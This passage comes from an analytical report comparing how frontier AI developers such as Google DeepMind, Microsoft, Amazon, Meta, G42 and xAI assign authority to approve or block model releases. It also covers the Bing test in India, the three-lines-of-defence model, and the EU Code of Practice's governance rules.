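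Version 3.1 also restored the governance section that version 3.0 had dropped. Its three sentences describe the structure as "well-established and comprehensive", with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", much as the EU's code of practice calls for. They also mention legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary that welcomes most of the update, calls the section "thin" and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement. That seems fair, since a company with no governance structure could have written the same three sentences.

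This was still the latest version on Google DeepMind's frontier safety page in July 2026.

### The bodies Google has described

In its yearly report on responsible AI, Google (2026) names two bodies that the framework does not. DeepMind's Launch Review forum reviews new models and "approves model releases". The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks.

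| Body | Where it sits | Power on the published text |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Council | DeepMind | In 2025, could approve response plans; oversight of how DeepMind carried out the framework |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | DeepMind | In 2025, could approve response plans |
| Trust & Compliance Council | Google | In 2025, could approve response plans |
| Launch Review forum | DeepMind | Consent right or decision power over model releases |
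| AGI Futures Council | Google and Alphabet | Advisory power |

The Launch Review forum is probably the "appropriate governance function" for most releases, or at least part of it, but this is a guess because the framework doesn't mention the forum. The framework also doesn't specify who chairs the forum or whether the people who built a model can vote on releasing it.

More is public about two of the older councils. In April 2025, DeepMind said that Shane Legg, its co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, and that Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, then senior director of responsibility, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. All three were senior enough to meet with anyone at DeepMind. But DeepMind described the AGI Safety Council as making recommendations and the Responsibility and Safety Council as advising research and product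 teams. Two months earlier, its framework had listed both among the bodies that approve response plans. The councils may have both advised and approved, or "approved" may overstate what they did in practice.

The Trust & Compliance Council is the most obscure of the five. Its name shows that it belongs to Google rather than DeepMind, but the framework does not identify its chair or members or describe its remit. Version 3.1 does not indicate whether any of the three councils still exists.

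The route for escalating safety concerns to Alphabet's directors is also weak. The AGI Futures Council usefully brings some of them together with managers, but it focuses on long-term issues and can only make recommendations. The framework gives Alphabet's board no role in release decisions. Alphabet is also an ordinary corporation, with no body like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's nonprofit to appoint directors with safety in mind.

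### The parent controls the products

DeepMind's forum approves models, but most people use those models through Google's products, such as its search engine, phones and office software. Google reviews these product launches separately, through central expert risk reviews and several forums for applications.

Suppose DeepMind approves a model for use in a chatbot, and six months later a product team connects the same model to people's email, calendars and payment details. The model can now do far more damage, but the change might never trigger a new full capability assessment. DeepMind repeats that assessment only when a new version of a model has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the original case for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 of its framework does call for a judgement on the risk from "the proposed external deployment". This could mean that each major product needs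 its own approval, but a product team could also argue that the model's existing approval is enough.

The separation has advantages, since product reviewers may know much more than DeepMind's researchers about how children use a search engine. But the separation becomes dangerous when each group assumes that the other has covered the cases that fall between their areas, where a moderately capable model gets powerful tools and a huge number of users.

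Google also controls DeepMind's timing, because its management decides who runs DeepMind and which work it should speed up. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis set out changes at DeepMind on 5 August 2026 in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since its founding, moved to a strategic role as chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the drive for quick results, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). In a memo to staff quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work".

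A DeepMind reviewer who wants to delay a launch must now disappoint a boss whose own boss has just asked for speed. Chief executives usually want to go faster, though, and Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis. None of this shows that Google has ever overruled a safety body at DeepMind.

### The risk assessors move to Global Affairs

Google also moved many of the people who supply the evidence. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September for Global Affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Gemini models for risks including those involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some staff feared that the move would make the team less independent and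 less able to spot dangers in new models.

According to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian summary of reporting by Quartz, King, who leads the team and is now a vice-president, said that its work wouldn't change and that it would keep its headcount, computing resources and access to DeepMind. Google said it was bringing its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence over models and products.

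Separating assessors from the people whose work they assess is good practice, and banks keep risk managers apart from traders for this reason. But Google moved its assessors into a lobbying and policy department, which has to present the company well to governments, and a finding that the newest model is dangerous makes that job harder. If Google wanted the team to be independent of the developers, it could have had the team report to a committee of Alphabet's board instead.

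Reviewers who sit far from the developers also learn less about what is being built. Google seemed to think so in April 2024, when it moved its Responsible AI team into DeepMind to work more closely with the people building the models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google announces huge company shakeup to ensure it remains at forefront* (2024) reported. Months earlier, it had broken up another internal reviewer, the Responsible Innovation team, which was part of Global Affairs. That team had reviewed more than 500 projects in a year, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*, and its break-up left employees unsure who would do such reviews. Google may have had good reasons for each change, but together they suggest that its review bodies last only until the next reorganisation. The framework doesn't protect them, because it doesn't name them.

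If King still co-chairs DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, one of its co-chairs now works in Google's policy department. That could help the council be heard at the parent company, or make it more cautious about embarrassing Google.

### Two Gemini releases

On 30 September 2026, Google gave only a limited group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Two weeks later, Dragan and Popa described the company's approach to the model's safety and security in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

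DeepMind's published rules show where a governance body should have acted:

1. DeepMind assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its first external release. It may skip this for a low-risk release, for example to a small number of trusted testers, but only if the governance function finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold.
2. If the assessment shows that the model has reached a critical level, staff write a safety case.
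3. The governance function decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. The Launch Review forum approves the release. This may be the same step as the third.

So under the rules, an internal body at DeepMind should have approved even the restricted release of Argon. The rules don't show who first proposed the restriction. If reviewers insisted on it against management's wishes, that would be strong evidence of a working consent right. If Google's executives chose it themselves, that would show they were cautious in this case, but it would be little evidence of the forum's authority.

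Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, a short document on a model's abilities and safety tests, until mid-April. In between, Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model for safety but considered the release "experimental", and would publish a card when the model became generally available. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them.

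Three weeks is a short delay, and a late document doesn't prove a late review. The word "experimental" is more worrying, because version 2.0 was then in force and required a governance body to judge a safety case only before "general availability". Google's label put the release outside that rule, although any subscriber could use the model. There is no sign that Google chose the label for this reason, and the rule applied only to models that had reached a critical level. But a product decision about a launch's label could have determined whether a council had to judge its safety case. Version 3.0 closed this gap six months later by covering all external deployments, which is probably DeepMind's best change to its governance rules.

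### The test case at Google

In a hypothetical case, DeepMind's evaluators report on Tuesday that a model has probably reached a critical capability level and that its safeguards are incomplete, but Pichai wants to launch it on Thursday.

Under Version 3.1, a model that has reached the relevant capability level can't be released outside the company until the governance function has reviewed a safety case and accepted the remaining risk. If the function refuses, or hasn't finished its review by the planned launch date, there should be no launch. A smaller release to trusted testers would be quicker to approve but would still need the function's approval.

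The framework is less strict about what counts as acceptable. If a competitor already sells an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, the function may count this in favour of launching. Anthropic's board and trust must approve any risk report that relies heavily on this argument, and OpenAI requires a public acknowledgement. DeepMind weighs it with other factors, including the effectiveness of the safeguards and the size of the release.

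Other answers are missing:

- **Who decides whether "probably" is enough.** The framework says "we". If the answer is that the model falls just short of every threshold, the framework deems the risk acceptable and no longer requires the function's approval. The Launch Review forum would still have to approve the release, by standards that the framework doesn't give.
- **Who sits on the governance function, and who can replace them.** A consent right is worth little if the chief executive can choose a different "appropriate" body on Wednesday.
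- **Whether a refusal is final.** The "escalation procedures" presumably take disputes to more senior people. At Google, the most senior person is Pichai, who wants to launch.
- **Whether any director hears about it.** Alphabet's board has no stated right to be told. DeepMind "aims" to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but sets no deadline.

A launch on Thursday would therefore break the framework if nobody had approved it, but might comply if anyone had. In practice, a company of Google's size has lawyers and compliance staff who would hesitate to sign a safety case written in two days. They may well be a better protection than the framework, although the public can't check that either.

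### Several councils, or one person to blame

There are decent reasons to have more than one council. Someone who can tell whether a model is hiding its reasoning from monitors may know nothing about consumer law, and an expert in consumer law is even less likely to know how to detect hidden reasoning. A council at DeepMind can catch a problem during training, while one at Google can catch a problem that appears only once the model is in a product. Several councils are also harder for one executive to control than a single officer would be.

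Whether review councils make a company safer depends on how their votes combine. Suppose each council has a 70% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a safety case, independently of the others. A single council would let the flaw through 30% of the time. If three councils must all approve, the flaw gets through only when all of them miss it, which happens 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If one approval is enough and management can keep asking until it gets one, the flaw is stopped only when all three spot it, so it gets through 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The "and/or" in version 2.0 allowed both arrangements.

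Real councils aren't independent, since they probably read the same report by the same evaluators, and this narrows the gap between the two figures. Requiring every council to agree would also block some sound releases. If each council wrongly rejects one sound safety case in ten, together they would block about 27% of sound releases, and managers would soon look for ways around them.

The objection that several councils blur responsibility is partly about psychology. A member with doubts can tell themselves that compliance staff will catch the problem, while compliance staff assume that the scientists already have. Anthropic's arrangement has many faults, but if a launch goes badly there, it is clear that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved it. At Google, an investigator would first have to find out which body was the "appropriate" one.

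Google could have both expertise and accountability. It could keep its specialist councils as advisers, have each put its view in writing, and name one senior person who must approve a release and whom only Alphabet's board can remove. Google may already have someone who does most of this job. If so, it would lose little by publishing that person's title.

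## Executives, boards and risk owners at the other signatories

Few of the other companies that signed the Seoul commitments have as many review councils as Google. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta leave the decision on a risky model to executives, while G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, leaves it to committees. xAI, now part of SpaceX, makes individuals responsible for particular risks but doesn't say who decides on a release. Most of these companies don't name the people involved, and almost none explain who appoints them.

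The wording matters because outsiders often have nothing else to go on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls the frameworks "limited as accountability functions" because their vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company would decide.

### Microsoft: officers who rule on a recommendation

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), updated in February, is separate from the OpenAI document of the same title. Staff rate a model's dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. If a rating is high or critical, they add safeguards and test again until it falls to medium or low. They then send the results, with a recommendation to deploy, to the "Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance program (or their delegates)", who make the final decision.

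Microsoft doesn't name these officers or state how many there are. The words in brackets also allow a delegate, who could be fairly junior because the framework sets no minimum rank.

The officers must decide on the recommendation and, unusually, also assess whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model can do and to reduce the risks. An officer who knowingly approves a report that staff wrote to please management therefore violates the framework, even if every number in the report is correct. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. Anthropic dropped a similar promise in February 2026.

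Microsoft's ratings don't yet cover loss of control or harmful manipulation. The company added both to its list of dangerous capabilities in 2026, but it is still researching how to test for them and how much risk to accept. If evaluators found that a model was resisting human control, the officers would have no published threshold to apply.

In the test case, someone at Microsoft would have to write a recommendation before Thursday's launch arguing that the incomplete safeguards have reduced the risk to medium or low. The officers then approve or reject it. If the staff who normally write the recommendation refuse, the officers have nothing to approve, on a literal reading of the framework. That could give fairly junior people real influence for a day or two. But the framework doesn't specify who writes the recommendation, so management could ask someone else.

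If a recommendation reaches the officers, they can reject it, which prevents the launch, or approve it and take responsibility for the claim that the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive isn't clearly one of them, but he is presumably their boss. He could also argue that similar abilities are already available elsewhere. At Microsoft this argument can come in early, because when staff rate a model's capabilities, they may consider how much it adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. A strong rival model could therefore help lower the rating to medium, and Microsoft's model would then need no further review under the framework.

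Microsoft's directors might learn of the dispute through ordinary board oversight or internal audit. Neither the board nor internal audit has a stated role in individual releases, and an audit would come long after Thursday.

### Amazon and Meta: who else is in the room

Amazon is more precise about who must be told when a model exceeds a threshold, though vaguer about who decides. Under its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, the evaluators report any such model to the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. "Amazon's senior leadership" then approves the safeguards and reviews the test results "as part of a go/no-go decision".

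The three recipients are a sensible mix, since the security chief and the lawyers have less at stake in the launch than the senior vice-president does. But Amazon doesn't say whether these three are the "senior leadership" that decides, or whether all of them must agree. That phrase would normally include the chief executive. If it does here, the person pressing for a launch could also be the one who judges the safeguards adequate. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above a threshold without appropriate safeguards, but this promise offers little protection when the same executives decide which safeguards are appropriate.

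Under version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign each model a risk level before safeguards are added. After a review of the remaining risk, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director can approve the model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

That "or" would let the Director approve a launch alone. But under a later section on accountability, deployment needs "the approval of the Chief AI Officer". Most likely, the Director handles routine cases and the Chief AI Officer makes the final decision, though an employee could reasonably read it either way. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that recent frameworks from five companies, including Meta, sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

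The Director also works under the Chief AI Officer, who must provide enough staff, money and computing power, a stronger commitment on resources than most companies make. However, the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, also leads the development of Meta's models, so the Director depends on the head of development for both a budget and final decisions. Meta's planned reporting system has a similar weakness. Staff will be able to report breaches anonymously, but every report will go to the Chief AI Officer, the Director and an internal governance team, apparently even when it is about the Chief AI Officer or the Director. Anthropic at least lets staff take a complaint about its Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member.

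### G42: from four names to a committee with more power

In February 2025, G42 (2025) announced a Frontier AI Governance Board to oversee "model compliance, safety protocols, and incident response". It named all four members:

- Andrew Jackson, the chief responsible AI officer, who led the board
- Alexander Trafton, the head of technology risk
- Martin Edelman, the general counsel
- Adele O'Herlihy, the head of responsible AI

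Few companies have publicly named the employees on a safety committee. Publishing the names also revealed a conflict of interest. Jackson was chief executive of Inception, a G42 company that develops AI models, so the work he oversaw could include his own company's.

Eight months later, the board had apparently become a "Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee". G42's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), from October, describes the committee in the same role, though G42's online summary of its framework uses the older name. The change gave the body more authority on paper. The board had only overseen safety work, while the committee has a consent right because it must "evaluate and approve" frontier uses of AI before deployment. G42's description of the committee doesn't name its members, so it isn't clear whether the original four still serve.

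The committee is one of several bodies involved:

- The Review Committee approves AI products before deployment. It can ask for changes and, "in extreme cases", halt a project, so it has both a consent right and stopping power. G42 describes it as independent and free of conflicts of interest with any team in the group.
- The Responsible AI Team runs the process from day to day. It hears from both committees and gives projects their final sign-off.
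- The Executive Council sets overall strategy, supervises the other bodies and reports to G42's board of directors. Its authority comes from the group's chief executive. In October 2025 G42 described the council as "ready to actively engage", which suggests that it had not yet done much.

In the test case, G42's rules are the strictest of the three designs. Its workflow requires independent testing of frontier models and a sign-off from the reviewers before a model goes live. If the frontier committee objects on Tuesday, or hasn't finished by Thursday, the model should not launch. The Responsible AI Team would also have to approve it. The chief executive could not claim that the committee had only given advice, because G42's published rules use the word "approve".

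He would have other options. G42 allows exceptions to its responsible AI policy if the business leader concerned asks in advance, and handles these requests through its company-wide risk management system. The transparency report doesn't identify who grants them. A temporary exception "until the safeguards are ready" would look reasonable on paper, but it would permit the launch the committee had refused. The chief executive could also appeal to the Executive Council, whose authority comes from him, or perhaps change the committee's membership. G42 could prevent most of this by excluding frontier models from the exception process, or by letting only its board of directors grant an exception for one.

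### xAI: people who own risks

A risk owner is a person whom an organisation makes responsible for managing a particular risk, such as card fraud at a bank. Naming one is meant to stop everyone from assuming that a problem belongs to someone else. xAI has used risk owners in at least its last two frameworks.

In its framework of 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) made risk owners responsible for reducing identified risks, watching for critical incidents and carrying out "periodic audits" of the company's compliance with it. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 gives them a smaller role and mentions them only in the section on reporting incidents (xAI, 2026). They must still reduce risks and watch for threats, but the new version drops the audits and refers instead to "ongoing legal and compliance reviews".

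Losing the audits may not matter much, because a risk owner who audits xAI's compliance is partly reviewing their own work, and a lawyer from another department might be tougher. The loss of fixed numbers is more serious. The December version allowed deployment only if a model answered fewer than one in 20 of the forbidden questions in an internal test on biology and chemistry. It also barred models that were dishonest at least half the time on a public test of lying under pressure, which is a very low standard. The June version refers to risk tiers and safety margins but gives no figures.

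Some of the new wording is stricter. In December, xAI said it was "conceivable" that the benefits of a release could outweigh the risks shown by a particular test. In June, it promised to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it had determined that the risks were acceptable, both individually and together.

The framework doesn't specify who makes that decision. It refers to the actor only as "xAI" or "we", and its governance section consists of two general sentences about internal structures, legal requirements and reviews.

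Dividing risks among owners also makes it harder to judge them "taken together". If one person owns the risk of biological weapons and another owns the risk of cyber-attacks, each might find their own risk barely tolerable even though the model as a whole is too dangerous to release. Someone has to assess the combined risk, and xAI hasn't publicly assigned that job to anyone.

On Tuesday in the test case, the evaluators would presumably tell the owner of the relevant risk. That person should start strengthening the safeguards at once, because reducing the risk is their stated duty. They might also refuse to accept the launch, but xAI's framework doesn't require their agreement. If the chief executive declared the risk acceptable on Wednesday, the launch could go ahead and xAI could say it had followed its rules. Six months earlier, the owner of a biological risk might at least have been able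 to point to a failed test and a published limit.

xAI may still have internal rules that let the risk owner block a release. In a company that moves quickly, a respected engineer may also achieve more by raising a concern informally than a committee does by writing a memo. But that influence would depend on the engineer's standing with management, which the public framework doesn't protect.

### The companies that assign less, or assign it elsewhere

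Naver, a South Korean internet company, places the final decision furthest from the people building the models. Under its 2024 *AI Safety Framework*, teams first discuss risks in a group called the Future AI Center. A risk management working group then chooses which issues to send to the board of directors, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision. None of the other companies in this section clearly gives directors the final decision. The weakness of Naver's process is that directors can decide only the cases the working group sends them.

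Nvidia's *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* gives separate risk-management teams the authority to "intervene" in development timelines and launch decisions, which could mean anything from raising a concern to stopping a release. Magic, a small American start-up, planned in its 2024 *AGI Readiness Policy* to appoint a staff member who would report to its directors every quarter on how it was carrying out the policy. This would give the board regular information but no stated say over a launch. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, has a rule of thumb in its 2025 framework that a new model is safe to launch if tests show no significant decline from the version already in use, so someone has to judge what counts as significant.

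Samsung and IBM each have a named governance body, but neither company gives its body clear power over releases. According to Samsung's *AI Ethics* page, updated in June 2026, its AI Governance Council provides "support, education, and oversight" and takes important issues to an AI Strategy Committee chaired by the chief executive. Samsung's *AI Safety Framework*, which covers AI that runs on its devices, leaves the development team to choose a remedy when testers find a weakness, and doesn't identify who decides whether the product is ready.

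IBM names the co-chairs of its Responsible Technology Board, Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi. The board's mission is to provide governance and standards. The co-chairs compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us", meaning that good brakes let a driver go faster. But a safety body sometimes has to stop a project. *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025), IBM's response to the Seoul commitments, refers to "organizational governance structures" without naming this board or any responsible officer.

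| Company | Body or post | Kind of authority over releases | Who appoints | Are members named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | Decision power | Not stated | No |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance & Sensitive Use Case Committee | Consent right | Not stated | Only those of the earlier board |
| G42 | Review Committee | Consent right and stopping power | Not stated | No |
| IBM | Responsible Technology Board | None stated | Not stated | Co-chairs only |
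| Magic | Staff member who reports to the board | None stated | Not stated | No |
| Meta | Chief AI Officer; Director of Alignment and Risk | Decision power | Not stated | By post |
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Decision power | Not stated | No |
| Naver | Board of directors or its risk management committee | Decision power over cases that reach it | Shareholders elect the directors | Directors are public |
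| Nvidia | Risk-management teams | Unclear; may "intervene" | Not stated | No |
| Samsung | AI Governance Council | Oversight | Not stated | Departments only |
| xAI | Risk owners | None stated | Not stated | No |

At the end of 2025, METR listed six signatories as having no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. These companies may have internal governance bodies too, but they have not publicly described what any such bodies could do in a dispute over a release.

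The column on appointments is nearly empty, which is a worse sign than the missing names. Readers can often find out who runs security at Amazon, but much less easily whether that person could be fired for saying no.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI, its partner and main supplier of advanced models, once ran a joint Deployment Safety Board with a more explicit power than anyone has under Microsoft's current framework. As OpenAI described it in 2023, the board had to approve decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain level of capability, such as GPT-4. The two companies had different interests, so each could in principle restrain the other.

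In 2022, before GPT-4's public release, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New York Times* in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft ran the test without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

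Microsoft at first disputed this through its spokesman, Frank Shaw, who told the paper that the Indian tests hadn't used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He added that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, with approval from a predecessor of the safety board. Microsoft later acknowledged that Bing had mixed in some results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. In the original article, OpenAI defended its safety record in general terms.

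The journalist Keach Hagey gives a fuller account in *The Optimist*, her 2025 biography of Sam Altman. She too reports that the test went ahead without the joint board's approval and that nobody told OpenAI's own directors. One independent director heard about it from an employee in a corridor while leaving a six-hour board meeting at which Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hadn't mentioned it.

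Shaw's reference to a predecessor suggests that the board's rules may have been less settled in 2022 than when OpenAI described them a year later. Microsoft's staff may have believed that a small test didn't count as a deployment, and Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him. But the most important dispute was whether an OpenAI model was involved at all, and Microsoft's change of account resolved that in his favour.

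The test shows how a consent right can fail without anyone overruling the body that holds it. Microsoft had a copy of the model and the computers to run it, so it could start the test whether or not the board had met. The board apparently could not have noticed until users complained. By then, refusing consent would have meant asking Microsoft to withdraw a product it was already preparing to launch worldwide.

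Microsoft's 2026 framework doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board, and it might not cover a similar test today. The framework applies to models that fall under certain laws on frontier AI, and to another company's model if Microsoft retrains it using more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A partner's unreleased model with only light changes could fall outside both conditions, in which case Microsoft's general rules for AI products would have to cover it.

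### Does it help to name a body as well as an executive?

The argument for relying on one named executive is that everyone knows whose job it is. Public evidence suggests that a board was supposed to approve the Indian test, but that no individual at Microsoft was clearly responsible for getting that approval. If one executive had been required to sign a statement that the board had agreed, the test would have been much harder to start by accident and harder to explain away.

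A name also helps staff. An engineer who finds something alarming two days before a launch needs to know whom to call, and "senior leadership" is too vague to tell them. Amazon handles this fairly well by listing the three people who must receive the report, though it is vague about who decides.

A committee can still be useful, as Google's councils can. The lawyer and the technology-risk specialist on G42's original board might have asked questions that wouldn't occur to the head of an AI laboratory. At Meta, the outcome may depend on how cautious Wang, who is responsible for building the models, feels at the time.

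But a committee whose members all depend on the same chief executive adds less than you would expect from its size, because four employees who could each lose their jobs for refusing may well behave like one. A body's name can also reassure the public without giving the body any power. IBM names its board's co-chairs but hasn't published any power the board has over releases. Amazon has given power over releases to people it doesn't name, and this probably has more effect on what the company does than IBM's arrangement has.

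A named body therefore seems worth having in addition to a named executive if a launch can't go ahead without the body's approval and someone outside the launch team will quickly find out if that approval is missing. G42 meets the first condition on paper, apart from its exceptions. The Deployment Safety Board seems to have met it too, at least in its later form, but failed the second condition in India. A company that can't meet both conditions would do better to rely on one named executive whom only the directors can remove.

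## What laws and risk-management standards require of internal safety bodies

Until recently, AI companies could design their internal safety bodies as they liked, or have none. Since August 2025 the European Union and California have brought in rules on how the largest developers govern themselves, and New York's rules follow on 1 January 2027. Six companies have also made promises to the White House. These rules mostly require a company to assign responsibilities, describe them and follow the description. None of them gives a safety body the power to stop a release. OpenAI's board committee has that power partly because of the company's separate agreements with two attorneys general.

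### Three lines and a board

The European rules closely resemble the "three lines" model, which banks and many other large companies use to divide up work on risk. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapted it for AI companies:

- The first line owns the risk. It consists of the people who build and sell the product, from the leader of one research project up to the executive in charge of research or products.
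- The second line supports the first and challenges it. Risk managers and compliance lawyers usually belong here.
- The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors.

At a bank, the trader who makes a large bet is in the first line and the risk manager who questions it is in the second. An auditor in the third line might later check whether the risk manager saw all of the trader's positions. The board oversees everyone, but most directors work part-time and rely on what executives tell them, so Schuett argues they need "an independent ally in the company".

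In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no good study of whether the model reduces risk, and only modest evidence that internal audit by itself does. For example, in a survey involving 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited business units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones.

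Critics of the three lines model say that the second line is often too close to the people making money, lacks the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that it sees only what they choose to show it. These problems could easily arise at an AI company, where the people who best understand an evaluation often work on the AI models themselves. It seems safest to use the three lines model to find gaps, without assuming that a company with all three lines is safe.

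### Where the AI companies' bodies fit

| Body or post | Place in the model | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's risk owners | First line | Until June 2026 they also audited xAI's compliance, which is third-line work |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) | Second line, judging by the duties | Jared Kaplan took the job while he was chief science officer, a first-line post |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Second line | No published rule keeps people who build the models off it |
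| Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk | Second line | The Director works under the Chief AI Officer, who leads the first line |
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | First or second line | It approves releases, and its membership isn't public |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Part of the governing body | It depends on management for information |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Outside the model | It has the right to elect most of the governing body |

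Bodies that can approve or refuse a release don't fit neatly into the second line. Schuett places a company's lawyers in the second line only if they support the first line and have no decision power. By that test, DeepMind's forum and Anthropic's RSO share responsibility for the risks they approve. This isn't a reason to take away their power, but it does mean that the third line should check how they use it.

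### The missing third line

No body in the table belongs to the third line. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, concluded from public information that the leading developers seemed to have no internal audit function, chief risk officer or board risk committee. OpenAI's SSC and the safety and risk committee of Anthropic's board have since partly addressed the lack of board risk committees.

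Internal audit has been slower to appear. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) noted that companies pay outsiders to test particular models and to certify their security, but found little evidence that anyone was checking company-wide governance or whether companies followed their own safety frameworks.

Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Alphabet are partial exceptions because they have internal auditors, though Schuett thought in 2022 that such teams often neglected AI's risks to society. Anthropic is another partial exception. Williams and Freund report that it has a third party review each year whether it has kept its main procedural commitments, which is probably the closest thing to a third line at a specialist AI company. Anthropic may also need ordinary internal auditors now that it has sold shares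 to the public, since most listed companies have them. But they wouldn't fill the gap if they checked only its accounts and not its Risk Reports.

An internal auditor could be very useful to existing safety bodies. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether people take the safety framework seriously or treat it as a formality. At OpenAI, an auditor could compare each of the SAG's recommendations over the past year with what leadership decided and report the results directly to the SSC, so the committee would no longer depend on the chief executive to tell it when he had overruled his advisers. At Google, an auditor could identify which "appropriate" body had approved each release.

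Schuett also warns that auditors slow things down, that senior managers can win them over, and that their value depends on how well they can spot bad practices. In other industries, people often complain that internal audit arrives too late. In the test case, an auditor who learned on Tuesday about a launch on Thursday could do little except perhaps call a director.

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels: the model itself, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and governance, which includes safety committees, release decisions and the power to override them. They rate governance audits as the cheapest and least disruptive, so companies have less excuse for not having them. They also expect the findings of governance audits to stay valid longest, because governance structures "change infrequently".

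That last assumption looks doubtful for AI companies. Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.4 in July, and Google reorganised its risk assessors twice in about two and a half years. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, all already public. A short review after each major release, with a fuller audit every year, would probably suit these companies better.

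### The EU Code: four jobs and who should hold them

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is a guide to complying with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its safety and security chapter deals with "systemic risk", roughly the risk that the most capable models cause large-scale harm. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for this risk into four jobs.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it | Line |
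|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or an independent council or board | Governing body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers under them | First |
| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the owners, including through risk assessments | At least one executive who is not responsible for research or products | Second |
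| Assurance | Telling the oversight body whether all of this is adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with an audit team "or equivalent" and outside help as appropriate | Third |

The third column describes a safe harbour. If a company follows it, as appropriate for its risks, the Code presumes that the company has defined its responsibilities properly. The company may instead divide the work in a way that suits its structure, and the Code has simpler versions for smaller businesses.

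ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary but the default way to show compliance with the Act, and notes that Meta declined to sign. The Act's obligations are mandatory and have applied since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could start enforcing them a year later, through measures that include requesting information, demanding access to models and recalling models.

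The strictest rule in Commitment 8 is that the executive in charge of monitoring a risk "must not also be responsible" for the business that creates it. Anthropic gave the post of RSO to its chief science officer. A company that did the same would fall outside the safe harbour unless a different executive did the monitoring. Meta hasn't signed, but if it did, its Director of Alignment and Risk could do the monitoring only if the director counted as an executive and didn't share the Chief AI Officer's responsibility for building models. An independent officer might still lack a co-founder's standing to refuse the chief executive.

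Commitment 8 also requires a company's governing bodies to ensure everyone with one of these jobs has enough staff, money, information and computing power. Few of the safety frameworks promise anything so specific. Another measure calls for a "healthy risk culture". The Code's examples of evidence of this include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a record of acting on staff reports.

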